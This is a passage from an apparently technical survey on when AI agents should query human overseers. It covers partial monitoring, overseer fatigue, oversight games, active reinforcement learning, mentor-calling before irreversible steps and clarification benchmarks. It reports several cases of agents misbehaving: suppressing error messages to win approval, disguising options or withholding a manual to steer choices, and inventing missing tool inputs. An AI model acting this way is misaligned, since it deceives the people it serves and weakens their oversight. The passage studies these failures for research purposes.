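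Let G list how much the person values each possible run. Let B be a table with one row for each possible log, giving the probabilities the person assigns to the runs that could have produced it. The person's replies depend on G only through BG, so if a change in values G′ satisfies BG′ = 0, people with values G and G + G′ answer every question the same way. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*, counting only those that could come from a consistent way of valuing the states in each run. They prove that in the best case, where the agent knows B exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the person's values up to this ambiguity and an added constant that affects no decision.

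In their main example, an agent installs CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, and can suppress any error messages. The log of a successful installation looks the same with or without suppression. Suppose, for illustration, that a person who sees this log thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the installation was ordinary and a 10 per cent chance that errors were suppressed. If they value an ordinary installation at 6 and one with suppressed errors at 1, the log is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 to them. If they value them at 5 and 10, the log is also worth 5.5. The agent ought to leave error messages on in the first case and suppress them in the second, but it cannot learn which case it is in from the person's comparisons of logs.

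Reading Lang and colleagues' result as a failure of global observability is this report's interpretation, since they do not use partial monitoring. In this reading, G is the unknown θ, and each comparison of two logs is an action whose signal depends on BG. Changing G within the ambiguity alters none of the signals. If such a change also alters which of two candidate actions is better, the agent cannot determine their loss difference from any set of signals, so the game is hopeless. If the change affects none of the agent's choices, it does no harm, so a designer should ask whether the ambiguity affects a decision, not just whether it exists.

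If an agent wrongly assumes that the person saw everything, the replies make it confident in a mistaken view. This can leave it worse off than in the hopeless version of the spam game, where its beliefs stay the same. Lang and colleagues prove that when an agent trained this way settles on a suboptimal policy, either the person overrates its work more than they would overrate the best policy, or the agent has accepted a worse result to stop the person from underrating it, or both. In the CUDA example, the agent learns to hide errors if the person is not suspicious enough. In a second example, it prints a long log that the person does not want, to show that it installed a package.

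Taking the person's limited view into account helps when there is no ambiguity. In the long-log example, doing so lets the agent work out the values completely from the replies. Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the values. In four tests with a simulated person, an agent that modelled the person's beliefs found the best action three times, while a standard agent never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained.

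A designer can also have the agent show the person the full record before it asks. The question then takes longer to answer, but the answer can distinguish the two cases. Even if this makes each question eight times as burdensome, the heuristic regret over a million rounds only doubles, from 10,000 to 20,000.

Sometimes the agent and the person each know something the other does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues describe an assistant that writes code to delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code for version 1.0 gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0, while running code for version 2.0 loses 5 on version 1.0 and gains 5 on version 2.0.

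If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse when using version 1.0 and agree when using version 2.0, for an average gain of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average gain is 1.75. Always asking is worse even though asking carries no penalty in this game and the assistant and the person have identical goals, because a person on version 1.0 cannot tell good code from code that would crash the computer. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. So the assistant should explain what it knows when it asks, if it can.

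### Tired overseers

People may also answer less carefully the more they are asked. As a simple model, suppose that ρ = 1/(1 + m/m₀), where m is the number of questions and m₀ is the number at which ρ has fallen to a half. Each answer is worth ρ² perfect answers, so the total information is

mρ² = m/(1 + m/m₀)².

This reaches its maximum of m₀/4 at m = m₀ and then declines. For m₀ = 1,000:

| Questions asked | Worth this many perfect answers |
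|---|---|
| 100 | 83 |
| 500 | 222 |
| 1,000 | 250 |
| 2,000 | 222 |
| 10,000 | 83 |

An agent that asks 10,000 questions learns no more than one that asks 100. Even 1,000 is too many if each question carries a penalty, because the first 500 provide 89 per cent of the maximum.

The decline depends on the assumption that a heavy load makes every answer worse, as when someone facing a long queue rushes from the start. If only the later answers get worse, and the agent gives them less weight, the total information never falls but levels off at m₀. In both versions, the total has a ceiling that does not depend on n. With information worth 250 perfect answers, the earlier estimate for a single phase of questions gives a worst-case regret from filing of about 0.17n/√250, which is 11,000 over a million messages and 11 million over a billion. Regret is again proportional to n, although every answer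 gives the agent some information.

Rest changes this. If the person recovers overnight and m₀ is 20 questions a day, 2,000 questions spread over 100 days are worth 500 perfect answers, while 2,000 questions asked in a single day are worth 0.2.

The best recent figures come from programming agents. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove inattention.

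A more informative test used dangerous commands. Testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6 per cent), according to a summary on the website Hyrax. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89 per cent. Anthropic used its comparison to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result.

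In the model above, ρ is the share of dangerous commands that people block minus the share of harmless ones they block. If people block 3 per cent of harmless commands throughout a session, ρ falls from roughly 0.14 to 0.02, and a late answer carries about a fiftieth as much information as an early one. The drop is smaller if tired people also block fewer harmless commands. Fitting the formula to these figures gives an m₀ of very roughly 10 to 20 requests per session, but two points cannot confirm the formula's shape, and the testers were far from perfect even at the start.

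The kind of question seems to matter too. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and Hyrax infers that users read plans carefully but click through individual requests. A reply that is the same 97 per cent of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information, while one that splits 61 to 39 carries up to 0.96. An agent may therefore learn more from a few questions about plans than from many about single steps.

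Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended oversight wears down the skills it requires. They add no new measurements but describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes and train on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next approval even less careful. The agent's own actions would then change the signal table, which partial monitoring theory treats as fixed.

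The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include breaks, rotating between tasks, reviewing related actions in one batch, and planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. Planted errors would let a designer measure ρ directly, but estimating it to within roughly 0.1 takes about 100 of them, and each one uses up some of the attention it measures. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

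### Overseers who choose whether to look

So far the person has answered whenever the agent asked. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the person also makes a choice. An existing AI system proposes an action, and an agent that controls the system either acts on the proposal or asks. At the same time, the person decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person oversees.

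Both sides share the same losses: a large one for an unsafe action, c_ask for asking and c_over for overseeing. In one experiment these were 50, 0.1 and 0.1. For a single step at which the proposed action is unsafe, and ignoring all later steps, the total losses are:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 50 | 50.1 |
| Agent asks | 50.1 | 0.2 |

The loss falls to 0.2 if the agent asks and the person oversees. But it is also stable for the agent to act without asking and the person to trust without overseeing, because either one changing alone would add 0.1 to the loss.

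Overman and Bayati prove that the safe pair of strategies with the least oversight is stable too, as long as neither side considers unsafe changes. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting instead of asking cannot make the person worse off by doing so. These conditions hold when the agent and the person have identical losses, but in that case the result is immediate. Neither theorem guarantees that two learners will find the good pair rather than the bad one.

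In one experiment, on a grid with patches of lava that the original system had never encountered, violations fell to zero, and the agent and the overseer each intervened in 28 per cent of steps. The overseer corrected the agent by choosing at random among the safe moves, so it did not need to know the best route. In a second experiment, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the agent asked in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the overseer checked in 99.8 per cent of risky situations and 2.7 per cent of safe ones. However, this overseer was a language model trained alongside the agent on the same losses, and a tired employee might not learn to check at the right moments.

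*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) explains how cooperation can fail when the agent knows about a danger the person cannot see. In one example, a warehouse robot is about to retrieve an item at high speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator on the floor has no access to the sensor readings. The retrieval gains 430 on average if the shelf is sound and loses 840 if it is not. The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, so they expect a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, while overseeing does not reduce it.

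If the operator does not treat a question as a warning, they still expect a gain of 49 when the robot asks, and they let it go ahead. The robot can predict this, so it goes ahead without asking, and the shelf comes down. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question raises the operator's estimate of the chance of a hazard to 100 per cent, and they stop the retrieval.

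For a retrieval that gains g if the shelf is sound and loses h if it is not, Tong derives two thresholds:

b\* = c_ask/(h − c_over) and q\* = (g + c_over)/(g + h).

Here b is the robot's probability that this operator minds the damage enough to want a shutdown, and q is the operator's probability of a hazard. If the operator understands the warning, asking is worthwhile whenever b is above b\*, which is 0.12 in the example. Otherwise, q must also be above q\*, which is 0.34. Harm is avoidable when b is above b\* but q is at or below q\*, as in the warehouse, where b = 0.5 and q = 0.3. There, an understood warning would save an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per retrieval. If overseeing lost 100 instead of nothing, q\* would rise to 0.42, and the operator would ignore more warnings.

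A robot with a good record has a low q, so it is more likely to be in this region. Its questions can still work as warnings if it asks rarely. Suppose hazards occur in 3 per cent of retrievals and the robot asks about all of them. By Bayes' rule, a question raises the operator's estimate above 0.34 only if the robot also asks about fewer than about 6 per cent of the sound shelves. If it asks about more, an operator who reasons correctly will ignore its questions. So an agent that asks too often loses its overseer's attention even if the overseer never gets tired.

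The failure can also correct itself over repeated rounds, because the operator sees what happens. In the warehouse example, any outcome of a hazardous retrieval raises the operator's estimate above 0.34, so they will oversee the next one. But learning this way has an expected loss of 840. The robot can instead ask even though the operator will trust it this time and the first hazardous retrieval will still go ahead, so that the operator takes later questions seriously. Tong shows that asking whenever there is a hazard is then better than never asking if b is above b\*/γ, where γ is the weight of a loss in the next round relative to one now.

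### Choosing whom to ask

For an agent with several overseers, the heuristic (c/ρ²)^(1/3) n^(2/3) implies that the best one to ask has the smallest c/ρ², where c is the regret each question adds. An expert who is right 95 per cent of the time has a ρ² of 0.81, and a colleague who is right 70 per cent of the time has a ρ² of 0.16. The expert is the better choice as long as a question to them adds less than about five times as much regret as a question to the colleague.

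In the hidden-utility bandit of Freedman and colleagues, the agent either takes a working action, whose value it does not see, or asks one of several teachers to compare two items. A teacher prefers an item that is better by Δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where β is the teacher's accuracy. Teachers therefore make more mistakes when the two items are close in value.

A perfect teacher can be less useful than an imperfect one, because a perfect teacher's answers show which option is better but not by how much. Suppose an assistant recommends conferences to a student. Papers at the first conference are 80 per cent applications and 20 per cent theory, and those at the second are 20 per cent applications and 80 per cent benchmarks. If applications, benchmarks and theory are worth 8, 5 and 1 to the student, the first conference is better, by 6.6 to 5.6. If applications are worth only 6, the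 second is better, by 5.2 to 5.0. A perfect teacher says that applications beat benchmarks in both cases, so their answers cannot settle which conference to recommend. An imperfect teacher with β = 1 prefers applications 95 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second, and a few dozen answers are enough to tell the cases apart.

Imperfect answers still have to be good enough to distinguish the two cases, though. One professor in the experiments had β = 0.01 and would prefer applications 50.7 per cent of the time in the first case and 50.2 per cent in the second. Detecting that difference takes on the order of 10,000 answers, but each experiment lasted 1,000 steps.

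Freedman and colleagues used 20 versions of the conference problem to test an agent that plans when to ask and which professor to ask. It earned more than agents that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped. Those agents could only ask the professor with β = 0.01, so part of the difference comes from having better professors to ask. In a fairer comparison, a planning agent that could decide when to ask but got a random professor each time typically failed to find the best conference.

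In a simulated vaccine trial, the "teachers" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a laboratory (RT-PCR) test. For small differences, the information in an answer grows like β², so one laboratory test gave about as much information as 50 surveys, and it also cost about 50 times as much. But every test also took up a step in which the trial could have vaccinated someone, for an expected benefit of up to 7.5, while the most expensive test cost only 0.31. When a question uses up a whole round, the overseer's fee may hardly matter, and the agent should ask the most accurate overseer. An agent that vaccinated at random and never tested earned slightly more during the trial than the planning agent, but it never found out which vaccine was best.

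An agent can estimate the relative accuracy of its teachers by giving them all the same comparison many times. Because accuracy can also vary by subject, *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses the question and the teacher together, but it assumes the agent already knows how good each teacher is at each subject. Both approaches also assume all the teachers want the same thing. If they have different values, averaging their answers mixes up mistakes and real disagreements.

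### Questions in disguise

An assistant can learn about a person's preferences without asking, by changing what the person sees and watching what they choose. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person choosing between two computers for a job. The person cares a lot about whether a computer specialises in graphics processors or ordinary processors, and a little about the processor's brand. Both computers have ordinary processors. The assistant can make one look like a graphics machine, see which the person picks, and use what it learns to choose computers for later jobs.

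Suppose choosing the wrong brand loses 0.1 and choosing the wrong type loses 1. The disguise leads the person to the wrong brand half the time, for an average loss of 0.05. Without the disguise, the assistant has to guess the type later and loses 0.5 per job on average. Much like a pure query, the disguise makes the present round slightly worse in return for information, so the assistant deceives the person even though it aims to serve their interests.

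The person could prevent this by using the choice between two ordinary machines as a code, such as picking the first to mean "I prefer graphics processors". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because the person and the assistant would have to agree on the code and the person would have to ignore their own preference about the brand. They prove that if the two can send each other messages, some optimal assistant never interferes, though they don't prove that every optimal assistant avoids it. The assistant can ask "Graphics or ordinary?" and leave the list as it is, so it gains nothing by deceiving the person.

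A channel for stating preferences does not help if the assistant hides information to prevent the person's mistakes. In one example, a person chooses between two settings for a command. The full manual page shows how much better one setting is, while a summary shows only which one is better. For a person with β = 1, the expected loss from mistakes is 0.14 with the manual and 0.07 with the summary. The assistant therefore does better by withholding the manual, even though neither side has private information to share.

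The theorem also assumes that sending messages carries no penalty. If an open question loses 0.1 and the disguise loses 0.05, an assistant that only minimises losses again has a reason to deceive. A strict query budget could have the same effect if it counted open questions but not hidden experiments. A designer who penalises asking should therefore put a larger penalty on changing what the person sees, or rule it out.

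## Asking within longer tasks and before irreversible steps

The query budgets above assume that rounds are separate and that a single mistake causes a limited loss. Many tasks break both assumptions. When an agent plans a trip, its early choices determine which choices it faces later, and an agent that deletes the only copy of a file cannot make up for it by working well afterwards.

### Paying to see how a step went

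Krueger and colleagues call their version of the problem *active reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning usually takes place in a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the agent's present state and action determine the probabilities of its next state. The agent tries to minimise its total loss over the task. In the active version, it sees the loss from a step only if it accepts a penalty c.

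In the simplest case there is one state, and the agent repeatedly chooses between k actions. The best plan is then to ask in every round up to some point and never again. If asking isn't worthwhile in one round, it is worth even less in the next, because the agent has the same beliefs and one round fewer in which to use an answer.

Finding the right point to stop is much harder, because it means planning for every set of answers the agent could receive. Even if each action has only two possible results, the number of cases grows like n^(2k) for k actions and n rounds. With 1,000 rounds, that is about 10¹² cases for two actions and 10¹⁸ for three.

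Krueger and colleagues therefore use a rule of thumb, the *mind-changing cost heuristic*. The agent estimates m, the number of answers in a row that it would need to change its mind about which action is best. It then works out the regret it expects if it commits to its current favourite for all the remaining rounds, and asks only if

cm < κ × (expected regret from committing now),

where κ is a constant that the designer chooses. Suppose κ is 1, 1,000 rounds remain, and the agent expects a regret of 0.02 per round if it commits. The right side is 20. If 15 answers could change its mind, the agent asks at c = 1, but at c = 2 it stops for good. The rule counts a whole run of answers, so it avoids the main fault of the knowledge gradient, which considers only one.

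In simulations with 10,000 rounds and fees of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the other methods, but it was more reliable across both fees. Two of the other methods didn't account for the fee and sometimes did badly as a result.

### Where to ask

When a task has several steps, the agent also has to decide which of them to ask about. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) illustrates this with two small tasks. In *Late Fork*, the agent follows a fixed series of steps and has a choice only at the end. In *Early Fork*, it makes its only choice at the start, and that choice determines every later step.

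A monthly expense report resembles Late Fork if the agent must log in, download the receipts, enter them and check the totals before it chooses between a summary and a full list. The person may dislike how long the download takes, but the agent has to do it either way, so the delay doesn't affect which option is better. If the agent asks about all five steps in each of 100 reports, 400 of its 500 questions cannot affect any decision. A journey resembles Early Fork if the agent first chooses between train and plane. Each has its own queues, transfers and delays, so the agent needs to know how much the person minds each of them to compare the two options.

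Krueger and colleagues' second heuristic takes this into account. For each step, the agent estimates V, the amount it would save per run of the task if it knew the loss from that step. It then asks about the step at most κEV/c times, where E is the number of runs left. With V = 0.02, E = 1,000 and κ = c = 1, it asks up to 20 times. For an unavoidable step, V is zero, so the agent never asks about it.

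Krueger and colleagues compared an agent that estimated V with one that asks about every step the first N times and picks N by simulating its whole future in worlds drawn from its posterior. The agent that estimated V did better in a ten-step task with many unavoidable steps, but worse in a ten-step chain with a reward only at the end, because it asked too many questions. When the fee for asking in the chain was 10, an agent that never asked did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues do not present these small experiments as a rigorous test.

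They also point out that the agent can learn where its actions lead without asking its overseer, so it should sometimes explore first and ask about losses only once it knows which steps it can avoid.

The standard methods don't help in either case. Posterior sampling and optimism never ask, for the reasons given earlier. An agent that learns the value of each action by trial and error soon stops asking, because it learns that asking only lowers its reward.

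Schulze and Evans tried to estimate the true value of an answer by simulation. Their agent draws possible worlds from its beliefs, simulates many futures in each, and compares the average results of asking and not asking. With unlimited simulations, this leads to the best possible plan. In practice, a standard version asked far too rarely. In its simulated futures, the agent mostly chose later actions using only what it had learned in reality, not the simulated answers. This made asking look worthless, so the agent learned nothing in reality either. Schulze and Evans fixed this with BAMCP++, a new version that lets the agent learn from the answers within each simulated future.

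The table compares it with two simpler rules at c = 0.5, on the longer versions of both forks. Each figure is the shortfall from the maximum possible reward, including the reward deducted for questions.

| Task | BAMCP++ | Ask about each step the first N times | Mind-changing cost heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fork, 30 runs | 2.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Late Fork, 50 runs | 6.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Early Fork, 30 runs | 6.2 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
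| Early Fork, 50 runs | 17.1 | 7.1 | 10.7 |

BAMCP++ does best over 30 runs, but the crude rule of asking N times does best over 50. Fifty runs of Early Fork contain 250 steps, and BAMCP++ had no more simulations to plan them than it had for the shorter tasks. The crude rule wastes some questions on unavoidable steps, but a longer task gives the agent more time to make up for the penalties for asking. The rule would probably do worse if some losses were much noisier than others, because the agent would then need many more answers about some steps than about the rest.

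### When asking takes effort

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can ask at any time, and the penalty for asking is always the same. Parisi and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2024, when they proposed *monitored Markov decision processes*. According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), partial monitoring inspired the idea. In these processes, the agent works in an environment and also interacts with a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the loss from its work. The monitor has its own states, which in examples from *Beyond Optimism* include the battery level of a measuring device and the location of a human expert.

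In another of its examples, the agent moves between cells and can press a button that switches monitoring on. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but receives a penalty. The best policy is to leave monitoring off and walk to the rightmost cell, but the agent can discover this only by pressing the button first. Asking is therefore a small task that the agent must plan. Similarly, if a delivery robot's supervisor sits in an office, the robot has to travel there to ask a question, so it does better to save its questions until it is passing by.

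Some losses may remain hidden wherever the agent goes. In the extreme case, the agent never sees any reward, which *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) gives as an example of a hopeless problem. When only some rewards are permanently hidden, *Model-Based Exploration* uses a minimax standard, which judges a policy by its worst case. The original method also learns a separate reward for each combination of state and action, so the agent has to observe every combination at least once, which is impractical in a large task.

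### Why a low average can hide a disaster

Suppose an agent takes a million steps and loses 0.01 each time it asks a question. If it asks before every step, it loses 10,000 in total. If it never asks, and its first step causes damage that adds a loss of 1 to every later step, it saves that 10,000 but loses nearly 1,000,000.

An agent cannot learn to avoid irreversible damage by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to low loss forever, the other to high loss forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. In a bandit problem, it could try each action once and keep the better one. Here its first choice is final, so whatever method it uses, there is a version of the problem in which it has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrong.

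Some definitions of regret conceal the problem. One compares the agent's action with the best action available in its current state, so an agent in Hell, where all actions are equally bad, has no further regret. Another common approach is to assume that the agent returns to its starting point at regular intervals. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state from which the agent cannot recover a *trap*, and points out that general methods designed for such restarts eventually enter every trap they encounter.

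A long task can still be unsafe even if the risk per step shrinks to zero as the task gets longer. If the chance of disaster in each step of an n-step task is n^(−1/2), it is one in a thousand for a million-step task, and the agent will last about 1,000 steps on average. To keep the total chance of disaster below 10 per cent over a million steps, the chance per step has to stay below about one in ten million.

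Suppose a disaster causes a loss of H, and asking a question that would prevent it causes a loss of c. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the probability of disaster is above c/H. If c = 1 and H = 1,000,000, the threshold is one in a million. An agent can hardly estimate such small probabilities from experience, because it would have to cause disasters to count them. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs that an agent should ask.

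### Calling a mentor before acting

In the following models, the overseer is a *mentor* who shows the agent what to do in its current state. A call to the mentor is not a pure query, because it also settles the current case. The models count calls separately rather than assigning a penalty to each one, and the aim is for calls to become rarer as the agent learns. All of the models assume a more reliable mentor than the evidence on tired and careless overseers supports.

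In Kosoy's model, the agent either acts itself or lets the mentor act while it watches. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The mentor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action.

The agent chooses its plans by a form of posterior sampling, but a safety check determines when it asks the mentor. Before each action, the agent checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent has not yet discarded. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor takes only safe actions. Otherwise the agent calls the mentor.

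Kosoy gives later rounds less weight instead of fixing a horizon. For a task of effective length n, regret is of order n^(3/4), and the number of calls is of order n^(1/4) with high probability. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 calls. Regret is measured against the best policy, so the agent can become better than its mentor. But the regret bound includes a factor of N^(3/2) for N hypotheses. Even without its other factors, the bound is below n only when n is above N⁶, which is a million for ten hypotheses and a trillion for a hundred.

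*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers an infinite list of hypotheses, which can include every world a computer could simulate. The agent takes the most probable hypotheses until they cover a fixed share β of its belief, such as 95 per cent, and follows the policy with the best worst case among them. This pessimism makes it avoid anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it better options. To decide when to call the mentor, it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It calls the mentor if this estimate exceeds the worst case for its own policy by more than a random margin.

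Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of a call falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. This holds for any such event, so nobody has to define disasters in advance. For each event, the list includes a twin of the true world that is identical until the event happens and then has the worst possible loss forever. The agent cannot tell the two apart before the event. If β is high enough, it always takes the twin into account, so it avoids the event or calls the mentor.

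However, β may have to be extremely high. Suppose the agent initially gives the true world a probability of 1/100 and the twin a hundredth of that. The theorem then guarantees a chance of violation below 1 per cent only if β is above 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter also give no rates, so their results do not limit the number of calls over a million rounds. The agent's calculations are feasible only for very simple lists of hypotheses.

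*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses similarity between situations instead of Bayesian beliefs. In each round, the agent sees a situation described by D numbers, and each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never sees these chances and learns only from its calls to a mentor. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. This total regret, not just the average per round, has to shrink to zero as the number of rounds, n, grows.

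Their first result is that this is impossible in general unless the number of calls grows in proportion to n. Suppose the situations lie evenly along a line with 100,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has an average risk of 2.5 in a million. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. If the agent makes 10,000 calls in a million rounds, it learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections, and half of its guesses elsewhere are wrong. The risks add up to about 1.1, so the agent has a one-in-three chance of avoiding catastrophe. The mentor is certain to avoid it. Over a billion rounds, with a million calls and ten million sections, the risks add up to about 11, and catastrophe is almost certain.

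This example satisfies *local generalisation*, the assumption that an action the mentor takes in one situation would be nearly as safe as the right action in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues add a second assumption, that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. This excludes a mentor whose answers switch back and forth arbitrarily often.

The agent learns which rule to follow from occasional random calls to its mentor, as in label-efficient prediction. Before it acts on a rule, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it calls the mentor. The random calls make mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps the risk from each mistake small.

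The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to Markov decision processes, where a mistake can also lead to worse states later. They prove that if the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe is at most R, its regret over n rounds is at most (n + 1)R. The proof relies on the fact that the agent never sees the risks, so its guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe at once, including ending up in a state that the mentor would have avoided. The agent's states are therefore almost as good as the mentor's, and each round adds only about R to the regret.

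Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Model | Guarantee | Calls in n rounds | Calls in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Regret of n^(3/4) against the best policy | n^(1/4) | 32 |
| Cohen and Hutter | At least as good as the mentor in the long run | No rate | No rate |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Extra chance of catastrophe of n^(−1/(2D+1)) | n^((4D+1)/(4D+2)) | 100,000 for D = 1, 720,000 for D = 10 |
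| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Regret of n^((2D+1)/(2D+2)) against the mentor | n^((2D+1)/(2D+2)) | 32,000 for D = 1, 530,000 for D = 10 |

With ten features, the agent in the 2025 model still calls the mentor in about half the rounds of a million-round run. Its calls have to cover the whole range of possible situations, which grows exponentially with the number of features. Kosoy's agent needs far fewer calls because its list of hypotheses is finite and it meets the same states repeatedly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent that started with data on ordinary situations could need far fewer calls than their bound. They also say the method isn't ready for practical use. It relies on the agent recognising every unfamiliar situation, which remains a major open problem.

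### Abstaining when there is no mentor

If nobody is available to answer, the agent may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent whose policy works well in familiar situations. In each round, the agent either follows this policy, which can gain up to 1 or lose any amount, or abstains, which gains and loses nothing. It sees a result only when it follows the policy. Abstaining is therefore safe but teaches the agent nothing, which is the reverse of a pure query.

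Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent can have infinite expected regret if it always acts in the first round and very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But when every situation is far from familiar, no method, however cautious, can guarantee regret below order n. A single trial could lose an amount proportional to n, while an agent that always abstains misses a gain in each of the n rounds if the policy would have worked.

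Their own method marks out a trusted region around the familiar situations and divides it into small cells. The agent acts in a cell until the results show that acting there does harm, and it always abstains outside the region. Regret is of order

n^((D+1)/(D+2)) (ln n)^(D+1),

plus n times the share of situations that lie more than ln n away from the familiar ones. Even with one feature and no distant situations, this comes to about 1.9 million for a million rounds, ignoring constants. An agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most a million. The bound falls below that of constant abstention only after about 25 million rounds.

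The method allows some bad results near the edge of the trusted region because the agent can make up for them over a long enough horizon. An agent cannot recover from a true trap, so abstention can replace a mentor only where the agent can survive its early trials.

### What experiments have found

In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) tested SPARQ, a robot learner that asks for help only when its progress has stalled or reversed. It waits after each question before asking another, and stops asking when it has used up its budget. In a simulation, a robot arm learned to pick up a cube from random positions on a table, and a simulated expert chose the action whenever the robot asked.

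| Method | Success rate | Share of budget used | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

SPARQ used half as much of the budget as constant asking, but random asking used slightly less than SPARQ and had a higher return. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which help is about equally useful at many moments. They expect SPARQ to do better in harder tasks but haven't tested this. The fee was also very low, at 0.05 per question. Even with constant asking, the fees came to less than 0.1 per successful pick-up, so the returns are of little use for deciding how to ask when a person's time is valuable.

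Language-model agents face the same decision when a request leaves something out. Most of the evidence suggests that they ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises several earlier tests. In one, ClarifyMT-Bench, ten models consistently asked for too little clarification, and this got worse as conversations got longer. In another, Noisy-ToolBench, agents that lacked information needed for a software tool tended to invent it. *AgentAbstain* itself pairs each case in which the agent should hold back with a similar one in which it should act, so an agent cannot do well by always asking.

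Asking more often doesn't help if the questions are poor. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unstated. Most of these omissions occur in tasks that involve finding information. In those tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, while no other model asked in more than 5 per cent. Of the 609 questions from all the models, only 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53 per cent were about a requirement the user had already stated, so the answers gave the agent no new information, and 23 per cent had nothing to do with any requirement. Most of the questions therefore used actions for little or no benefit.

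The benefits of asking were uncertain. Among attempts at the same task, those that included a question did better for four models and worse for five. The answers were sometimes at fault, as 9 per cent conflicted with the task. Cases with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others, although the cases with conflicting answers may have been harder to begin with.

Two other recent papers try to direct questions at what only the user can know. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), before each action, the agent rates how much the request leaves open, separately from its confidence in the action. Its instructions tell it to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably has a particular one in mind. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a separate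 assistant to decide whether to ask. This assistant may ask one short question about the user's intent, but not about anything the agent could look up with its tools.

Neither of these prompts takes into account how much damage a wrong guess would do. Under the c/H rule, an agent should check before deleting the only copy of something even if it is almost sure the user wants that, but it can guess the colour of a chart even if it has no idea what the user prefers. Users can also say in advance which steps they want to review before the agent takes them. In *PersonaCUABench*, on tasks that required action, agents asked in 78 per cent of cases when the user had requested a review, mostly to confirm, but in only 16 per cent when the user had told them to go ahead.
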